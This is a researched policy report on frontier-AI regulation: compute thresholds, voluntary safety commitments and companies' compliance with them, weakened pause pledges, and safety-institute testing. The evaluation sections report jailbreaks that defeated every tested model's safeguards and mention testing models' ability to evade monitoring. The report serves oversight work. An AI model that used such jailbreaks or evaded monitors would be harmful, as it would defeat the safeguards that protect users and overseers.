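Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. At the same rate of improvement, a model as good as GPT-4 would have needed only 3.5 × 10^24 by March 2024, five months before the AI Act entered into force. DeepSeek-V3 used about that much and was clearly better than the original GPT-4.

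Meanwhile, the largest training runs were growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, according to Epoch AI. These two trends are reasons to move a threshold in opposite directions. A government that wants to cover only the most advanced models has to keep raising the threshold, or it will end up supervising dozens of ordinary ones. If it wants to cover every model that can help with a particular attack, it has to keep lowering the threshold. The EU defines its top tier by comparison with the most advanced models, which implies raising the threshold, while the American definition implied lowering it. Recital 111 calls for adjustments to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" but does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

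The best recent evidence that training compute has become a weaker guide to capability comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. The projection of 30 models above 10^26 may therefore be an overestimate.

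Biden's threshold would therefore have missed most of the year's models from Anthropic, one of the three leading developers. California's SB 53 uses the same number. The EU's threshold of 10^25 has probably held up better, since a model can be well below 10^26 and still exceed it, although Anthropic has not published figures for each model. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the discussion site LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. If that is right, the totals are not low simply because they omit part of the training. One commenter there pointed out that because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest Claude models may have used more than 10^26.

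Reinforcement learning is also one reason a model can be more capable than the scale of its pre-training suggests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than its reasoning model o3 but scored 12 points lower. The companies measured prediction on different data, so the comparison between them is rough. Neither threshold counts the computing power a finished model uses to think through a question, although this can also make the model more capable.

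### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this but reply that the threshold is only a first filter. It is meant to find the few models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models then show how dangerous they are. Compute suits this purpose because a developer knows the figure in advance, can calculate it without disputes over which benchmark to use, and cannot lower it without giving up something useful. A capability test can be run only once a model exists, and a developer can make a model look weaker by testing it carelessly. Someone training a small model for a hospital or a bank can also see at once that the top-tier rules do not apply.

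This is a good argument for having a threshold, but only if someone also looks at models below it. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models, so a model like DeepSeek-V3 could enter the top tier if the Commission found its capabilities or reach equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Biden's order gave Commerce no comparable procedure for a single model. The department could change the technical conditions for everyone, and the order required it to update them regularly, but until it did, companies had to report only the models that met the existing numerical conditions.

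David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, makes the opposite complaint, that the filter catches too much. On 30 November 2026 he objected to a proposed American safety threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that it would burden smaller developers and was about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27. Kaplan's statement four days later weakens the second point, at least for Anthropic, because most of its 2026 models were above the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. The first point is stronger. At Clark's prices, a company can cross 10^25 for about $10 million, and testing and securing a model properly could cost a lot by comparison. Lawmakers could keep the lower threshold and still meet this objection by adding a minimum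 training cost, as SB 1047 did, or by exempting companies with small revenues.

Others would rely less on compute. Under Trump's order of June 2026, classified tests of models' cyber abilities determine which models are covered. These tests measure one danger directly, but a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will be covered. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. This measure would reflect better algorithms as well as extra compute. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. He would test the finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, measure how much AI contributes to building its successors, and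 give outside evaluators access to the laboratories' internal processes. These methods would measure the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they are harder to write into law. Kaplan also works for a company that such a law would regulate.

The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the number, or to add benchmarks and other indicators, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The consolidated text of July 2026 still gives 10^25, the number negotiators agreed on in 2023, when only a handful of models had reached it.

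## What did companies promise, and did they keep their promises?

Governments obtained or drew up four main sets of promises for AI companies between July 2023 and May 2024. None of the sets used a compute threshold or assigned an outside body to check compliance. The largest developers can point to public evidence that they kept most of their promises to the White House, but the other signers can do so, on average, for less than half of theirs. The most demanding promise was to stop work on a model that was too dangerous. By the summer of 2026, four leading companies had weakened or dropped their versions of it.

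| Promise | Who made it | Models covered | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July and September 2023 | Seven companies, then eight more, then Apple in July 2024 | New models more powerful than existing ones | None | Nobody |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | No signatures; the G7 addressed it to developers | The most advanced AI systems | None | Nobody; since 2025 companies can report on themselves |
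| Safety policies for Bletchley, October 2023 | Seven companies | Frontier AI | The summit on 1 November 2023 | Anyone who reads the policies |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Frontier AI | The Paris summit in February 2025 | The companies themselves; they explain what role outsiders have, "if at all" |

### The White House commitments

The White House text groups the eight promises of July 2023 under safety, security and trust. For safety, companies promised to red-team every major new model within scope, with help from outside experts. The tests would cover weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. The companies also promised to join a forum for sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

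On security, the companies promised to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, which meant giving access only to staff who needed it and running a programme to detect insider threats. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws. On trust, they promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish a report on each significant new model, research harms such as bias, and use frontier AI on problems like cancer and climate change.

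At first, the promises about particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The promises therefore did not cover any model on the market at the time, or any later model that was only as powerful as GPT-4.

That clause would have exempted most of the eight companies that joined in September, since firms such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce were unlikely to overtake GPT-4. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead uses the most advanced model "produced by the company making the commitment" as the benchmark, so even a company well behind OpenAI had to test its next flagship. Under either version, a company could release a model smaller than its flagship without any of these duties, even if far more people used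 it.

Neither clause makes clear what "current" means. If it refers to the date of signing, the July version covers every later model that is better than GPT-4, which by 2026 would be nearly all new ones. If it refers to the date a new model is released, that version covers only models that are better than every rival available at the time.

The September text is also weaker in places. Companies had to share information only in ways consistent with their "contractual obligations", and had to consider each danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The second qualification is sensible for a company that makes image-editing software, but each company decides for itself which dangers are relevant.

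An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023) immediately noted that some of the promises called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called the promises a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" in the think tank's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

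### The Hiroshima code and the Bletchley policies

The G7 countries published their code of conduct on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order. The code came out of talks their leaders had started at a summit in Hiroshima that May. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, count 11 commitments in the code, on topics such as risk management, data protection, technical standards and transparency reports. The sixth covers the security of model weights.

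Much of the code resembles the White House list, but companies signed that list and did not sign the code, so it is harder to accuse any of them of breaking it. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a scheme in which developers can answer standard questions about how they apply the code. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

Before the Bletchley summit, Britain instead encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies. On 27 October, the UK government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what these policies might contain. The guide describes nine processes. Six match promises companies had made in July, such as red-teaming and securing model weights. Two others cover monitoring misuse after release and keeping dangerous material out of training data.

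The ninth, "responsible capability scaling", became the most influential. Under it, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and what test results would show that a model had passed that limit. For each limit, it commits to specific protections, such as tighter security or stronger safeguards against misuse. It tests the model during development and before release, and prepares to pause if the model reaches a limit before the protections are ready. The limits should be precise enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind a month earlier.

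The UK government stressed that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination" of the processes in its guide. Seven companies published policies, but each chose what to include, so they had few commitments to break. The guide was more useful as a standard for assessing companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored companies against it in 2023, in one of several early assessments that Wang and colleagues cite.

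At the summit, leading developers also agreed to let governments test models before release, but three of the four involved had reportedly not done so by April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### What the Seoul signers promised

The Seoul commitments turned responsible capability scaling from an idea in a guide into a promise with a deadline. Sixteen companies from six countries agreed on 21 May 2024 to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It has eight numbered commitments, and the central ones require a company to:

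- assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples
- describe how it will keep risks below those thresholds
- set out what it will do if a model reaches one
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds

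The signers also affirmed a list of current best practices that closely follows the eight White House promises. This meant that companies that had never dealt with the White House, such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, took on most of those promises too.

The companies kept considerable freedom. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It can withhold details if the harm from publishing them, through increased risk or the release of commercially sensitive information, would be out of proportion to the benefit for society. It can also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The thresholds are supposed to be clear enough to assess whether a model has breached them, but the text leaves that assessment to the companies.

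### Testing the White House promises against the record

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of the 2023 promises. They used the original wording to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

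| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The average for all 16 was 53%. The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and they averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. (Two figures in the paper do not fit the rest of its data. It prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its averages work only if Adobe scored 50%. It also gives two averages for weight security, 17% and 22.9%, and only the lower one matches the companies' scores.)

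Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-threat programme. The next-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but it is inflated because companies that make no such models received full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

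All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every listed risk, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

A low score may reflect secrecy, because the researchers gave a zero whenever they found insufficient public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliges companies to publish much. A company with excellent security might not disclose how it guards its model weights, since the details would help a thief. Some signers build mostly on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect.

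But secrecy cannot explain all the low scores. At least one company earned each of the three points for weight security, so companies can disclose something about their security without weakening it. Companies also have no good reason to hide a reward programme, because it works only if outsiders know about it. The eight companies that scored zero on that commitment therefore probably had not kept it.

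A high score does not show that the promise changed what a company did. OpenAI published the results of outside red-teaming for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised to do such testing. Wang and colleagues' automated search covered conduct from the start of 2023, so companies could earn points for what they did before they signed. The researchers suspect that the July signers scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. To measure the effect of the promises, someone would need to score the same companies' conduct from before July 2023, or compare the companies with similar ones that never signed.

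The scoring was also generous where the promises were vague. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. An earlier and simpler check by MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues summarise, had similar results. Six of the seven original signers answered the magazine's questions a year after signing. They had made progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but there was less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

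### How many published a framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company either published a safety framework or did not. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. As of March 2025, a month after the deadline, the original 16 signers stood as follows:

- Ten had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft.
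- Two had done something less. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- Four had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI in China.

At most ten of the 16 therefore kept the promise on time. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, took a stricter view. Its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), reported that most signers had failed to meet every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something.

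Of the four companies that had joined since Seoul, Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, while the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax did not. The number of signers with a framework was still 12 in December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the eight without one included all three Chinese signers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish full frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Signers faced no formal consequence for missing the deadline.

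Still, the Seoul commitments offer the best evidence that a voluntary promise changed what companies did. Ritchie and colleagues note that the commitments built on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, so those three were promising to continue an existing practice. The other nine companies on METR's list published their first frameworks later, several of them only days before the Paris summit. The deadline and the attention of governments probably pushed them to publish. But independent experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice in the same months, so any company that expected to need a framework for Europe had a second reason to write one.

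### How good the frameworks were

Of the 12 frameworks METR compared, nine set capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. The signers had promised all three. Only six of the 20 signers had published a framework that contains them all: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's framework contains none of them.

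*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) judged the same 12 documents in much more detail, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

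The frameworks were often weakest on the points that would let an outsider hold a company to its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important decisions, including whether to pause. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive role similar to that of a chief risk officer. Several frameworks measured a model's risk against what competitors had already released, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards together.

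These scores are harsh in one respect, because aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents and regulation to learn from, while most of these frameworks were less than a year old. Stelling and colleagues accept that low marks may be natural at this stage. The companies' governance scores are harder to excuse, because appointing a risk officer or arranging an audit requires no new science. A company that combined the best governance practices of all 12 would have scored 75%, but the median company scored 20%.

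There is little evidence on whether companies follow their safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviews because compliance is often unclear. By then, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission such reviews.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, based on their own survey answers. It lists OpenAI's implementation as in progress and Google DeepMind's and Meta's as unclear. Eight months later, the institute gave xAI an F overall and found no procedure at the company linking a threshold breach to a deployment decision. xAI's survey answer could still have been honest if its framework required very little.

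### The retreat from pausing

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 contained the clearest promise to pause. It defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and it committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy and dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause.

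An Anthropic executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company would no longer bind itself in advance and would respond flexibly instead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now consists of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for its own safety work, and risk reports that outside experts can review. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions, up to 3.4, as many as Anthropic had issued in the policy's first two years.

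The argument about competitors is partly convincing. If one careful company stops and its rivals do not, the rivals will still develop the dangerous capability, perhaps a few months later, and the careful company will have less influence over what happens next. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it promised to pause. Such a promise is easy to make while the thresholds are far away, and it is worth something only if the company keeps it when they are close. The new risk reports may be more useful than a pledge nobody could enforce, because outsiders can examine them, but that depends on how much Anthropic lets people read.

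The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The institute is an advocacy group that called for a pause in 2023, so criticism from it is to be expected, but seven outside experts do the grading. One of them described the changes as a "moving goalpost". The panel still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-.

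These changes may have broken the Seoul commitments. Signers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and the text makes no exception for companies whose rivals continue. A policy of continuing because rivals do is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the commitments also allow a company to move its thresholds, and to change its approach if it publicly explains why, as Anthropic did. No institution has the authority to decide whether a company broke the commitments.

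In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support depended on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger or end a pause.

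### Were voluntary promises worth having?

Supporters of voluntary commitments point first to their speed. The White House obtained its first signatures within months, whereas the EU took years to bring its obligations for AI models into effect. Voluntary commitments can also cover companies in different countries more easily than laws can. The Seoul signers had headquarters in the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, and no government could have imposed a common rule on all of them.

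The flexibility of voluntary promises also helped. In 2023 nobody knew what a good safety framework looked like, and regulators learned more from a dozen companies trying different versions than they would have from a single official template. Lawmakers in Europe and California later wrote such frameworks into their rules. Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order did not affect the White House promises, although that is little evidence of whether companies still follow them.

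The commitments made at Seoul in May 2024 had less international reach in practice than the list of signatories suggested. Of the nine American companies that signed, seven published a framework for severe risks, IBM published a document that fell short of one, and Inflection AI published nothing. Of the seven signatories from elsewhere, only Cohere, G42 and Naver published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most important Chinese developers, never signed.

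Monitoring is the more serious weakness, and governments could have reduced it without passing a law. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, six months after signing, on what they have done to keep each promise and what they changed because of it. The White House could have asked for these reports in July 2023, when the companies were eager to cooperate. The reports would also have settled much of the uncertainty about weight security, since a company can confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without describing how it works.

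*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also weakens the case for waiting until the science matures. It starts from the same facts as defenders of voluntary promises: people understand the risks poorly, safety practices are new, and companies know more than regulators do. It concludes that governments should make high-level principles mandatory, watch closely how developers apply them, and add detailed rules later. Under such a law, a company could still experiment, but it could not abandon the principles when a competitor pulled ahead.

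Anthropic's reason for abandoning its pledge supports that conclusion. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down unless regulators act. If they are right, voluntary promises can get companies to take steps that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a document or testing a model they already planned to test. But a promise to give up a lead over competitors needs either a law that also binds those competitors or an agreement that all of them can verify.

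## What could the safety institutes do?

Rival companies can verify an agreement only if someone outside those companies can test their models. By the end of 2024, three government bodies were responsible for such testing. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) could test a model before release only if its developer agreed. EU law gave the EU's AI Office the power to force a company to provide access to a model, but only from August 2026.

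### Money, staff and powers

British ministers set up the UK institute by announcement, and the US Commerce Department created the American one inside NIST. Neither institute had its own statute. The European Commission also founded the AI Office by its own decision, but the AI Act then gave the Office rules to enforce.

| | UK AISI | US AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Commerce Department's decision | Commission decision, then the AI Act |
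| Parent body in 2024 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | The Commission's technology department |
| Money, as of October 2024 | £100 million until 2030 | $10 million for 2024/25 | €46.5 million to set it up |
| Staff | Over 30 technical researchers in May 2024; about 100 people in May 2026 | About a dozen in October 2024 | 36 in the evaluation unit in July 2026 |
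| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Can it act on what it finds? | It can only advise | It can only advise | It can order fixes or have a model withdrawn |

The sums come from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) and cover different periods and purposes. The British money had to last until 2030, the American money covered one year, and the European money paid for setting up an office that also supervises companies under the AI Act. Spread over the years to 2030, the British £100 million comes to about $20 million a year, or about twice the American budget, although TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put the British budget at around ten times the American one.

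The funding gap has probably widened since then. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports £360 million in government funding for the British body, over an unspecified period, and about $10 million for its American counterpart in 2026.

For the AI Office, staff numbers are a better guide than the set-up fund. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted the people in its evaluation unit five days before the enforcement powers began. Politis gives a total of 71 for the two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. Even if the Commission fills them all, it will have about 111 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph (2026), in *How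 Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Hiring was the British institute's main early achievement. In June 2023 the science department employed one AI researcher. Within a year the institute had over 30, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It now pays staff below the top level up to £145,000, a small fraction of what some of them could earn at an AI company.

The AI Office's powers increase in steps, starting with requests for documents. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API (the interface other software uses to send requests to a model) or by other technical means, and can ask for the source code. Article 93 then allows it to require the company to reduce a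 risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also accept a company's offer to deal with a risk and make that offer legally binding.

A developer that ignored the British or American institute broke no law.

### How a government evaluation works

Safety institutes have to negotiate access to a model before they can evaluate it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to let British officials test new models before release, and in June Rishi Sunak announced that they would give "early or priority access". Nobody had settled what that access would include. According to TIME, the government asked for the model weights, which would have allowed a deeper examination than sending the model questions. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft and expected other governments to ask for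 them too. Officials then realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and dropped the request.

Officials also worried that if a company could watch the tests on its own computers, it might adjust the model to pass them. Under a compromise, the companies would not log the institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers would not type in classified information. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, the testers would ask about a harmless one that requires the same laboratory skills.

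Both institutes focused their tests on biology and cyberattacks, two of the dangers governments had named in 2023, and on software skills that could speed up AI research. They also tried to get around models' safeguards.

Some tests are lists of questions. Usually another AI model grades the answers and a person checks the grades. In other tests, the model acts as an agent. The testers' software sends it a task, a description of the available tools and a record of every step so far. The model replies with its next action, such as a command to run. The software runs that command on an isolated virtual computer, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record to the model. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

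Before the main tests, staff test the model on a smaller set of tasks and fix any prompts or tools that limit its performance. A model that fails because of faulty tools would look safer than it is. Testers also spend much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would cost, so a determined user with a bigger budget might get better results.

The institute then gives its findings to the developer privately and may later publish a summary. There is no pass mark. In their technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model is safe or suitable for release.

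### What the British tests found in May 2024

*Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, the UK institute's first published results, covered five language models that were already publicly available. The institute identified them only by colour.

The models answered more than 600 unpublished questions on chemistry and biology, some worded as a novice might ask them and others as a specialist might. People with PhDs or relevant work experience also answered questions, with web search and up to an hour for each. Most models did about as well as these experts. This is limited evidence that the models are dangerous, because in three of the four subject areas only two or three experts answered each question, and answering a question about an experiment is much easier than carrying out the experiment.

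The cyber tests used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text by breaking a code or exploiting a flaw. The best models solved more than half of 83 puzzles for high-school students, but made little progress on 12 for university students. Staff also wrote ten new puzzles whose solutions could not have been in the training data. The models did about as well on these, which suggests they had not simply memorised answers.

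Two of the models completed 20% to 40% of software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour. Neither completed any of the long tasks, some of which would take a person up to 20 hours.

The safeguards did worst. Without any attack, the four models tested refused most harmful requests, and the highest compliance rate was 28%. When the institute used simple attacks, such as wrapping the question in a prepared template, every model complied with almost every request at least once in five attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* puts the success rate at 90% to 100%. The attacks hardly reduced the accuracy of the models' answers to harmless questions on similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably accurate too.

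The institute gave each developer detailed findings on its own model and withheld the names from the public. This may have helped to keep the companies cooperative, but outsiders could not tell which company's safeguards were weakest or press it to improve them. The institute also wrote that its work "does not provide any assurance" that a model is safe or unsafe.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

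The two institutes named the developers when they published the results of joint tests later that year. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* appeared on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed on 18 December, 13 days after o1 came out. Each institute ran its own tests, and both compared each new model with older ones.

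| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November | Best older model, November | o1, December | Best older model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber puzzles | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
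| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

NIST's summary gives o1's score on the apprentice-level cyber tasks as 36%, but the full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, which would put it level with the best older model. The institutes concluded that o1 mostly performed about as well as the other models, except in cryptography, where it solved three puzzles that no other model had.

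Many of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. All four older models in the December test had also been tested in November. Their highest score on the apprentice-level tasks rose from 36% in November to 46% in December, while the highest score on the American machine-learning tasks fell from 57% to 49%. The models were the same or nearly the same, so most of the change probably came from how staff ran the tests, or from chance. The number of attempts alone matters a great deal. On the American cyber puzzles, o1 scored 45% when one success in ten attempts was enough, but averaged 35% on single attempts.

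The o1 results are also limited because staff received an early version that had trouble using tools and lacked some of the protections planned for release. They worked around the tool problem, but a better version might have scored higher. The missing protections may be why the institutes published no safeguard tests for o1.

To test biology, the American staff used public multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts, but with the right software it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute withheld its biology results for both models. It may have had good reasons, but as a result the public learned least about a danger that was among governments' main concerns.

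Both institutes bypassed the safeguards of the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet they tested. They told Anthropic, which released the model anyway. The decision was not especially reckless, since similar attacks worked on every leading model and this one's dangerous abilities were modest, but it shows that an adverse finding obliged a company to do little.

Both reports describe the testing time only as a "limited period", and warn that users with more time will probably find better techniques.

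It is also hard to tell what the developers did with the results. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), its safety report on the model, mentions the government tests but omits the findings. The British institute often does not disclose whether a company has acted on its advice, citing security and intellectual property.

The clearest signs that government testing has made particular models safer come from later models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes attacked several versions of the company's system for blocking harmful requests before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and how their findings helped to strengthen that system, though this is the company's account of its own conduct. The Economist reported in February 2026 that the British institute had found serious flaws in a model that could have helped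 someone develop biological weapons, and that these were fixed before the model's launch.

### The dispute over access

At Bletchley in November 2023, 11 countries and the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to work together on testing. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of these companies had still not given the British institute early access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures.

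The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was more positive in the AI Security Institute's progress report that May. He wrote of "real engagement" from the companies and said that the institute had already tested one frontier model before its release. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, since TIME later reported that the institute had tested it early and found no significant new risks. Hogarth and Politico could both have been right, because only one company had kept its promise.

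The companies had some reason to complain about procedures, since a developer with a few weeks before a launch does not want to arrange two sets of tests with different rules. On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the ministers responsible for the British and American institutes, signed a memorandum committing the institutes to compatible work on testing, standards and research, including at least one joint test.

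Access improved after that. In June, the British institute tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its US counterpart. In August, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their models, and the joint tests followed in the autumn. In October, Biden issued a national security memorandum that assigned the US institute to test new frontier models but gave it no power to require developers to provide them.

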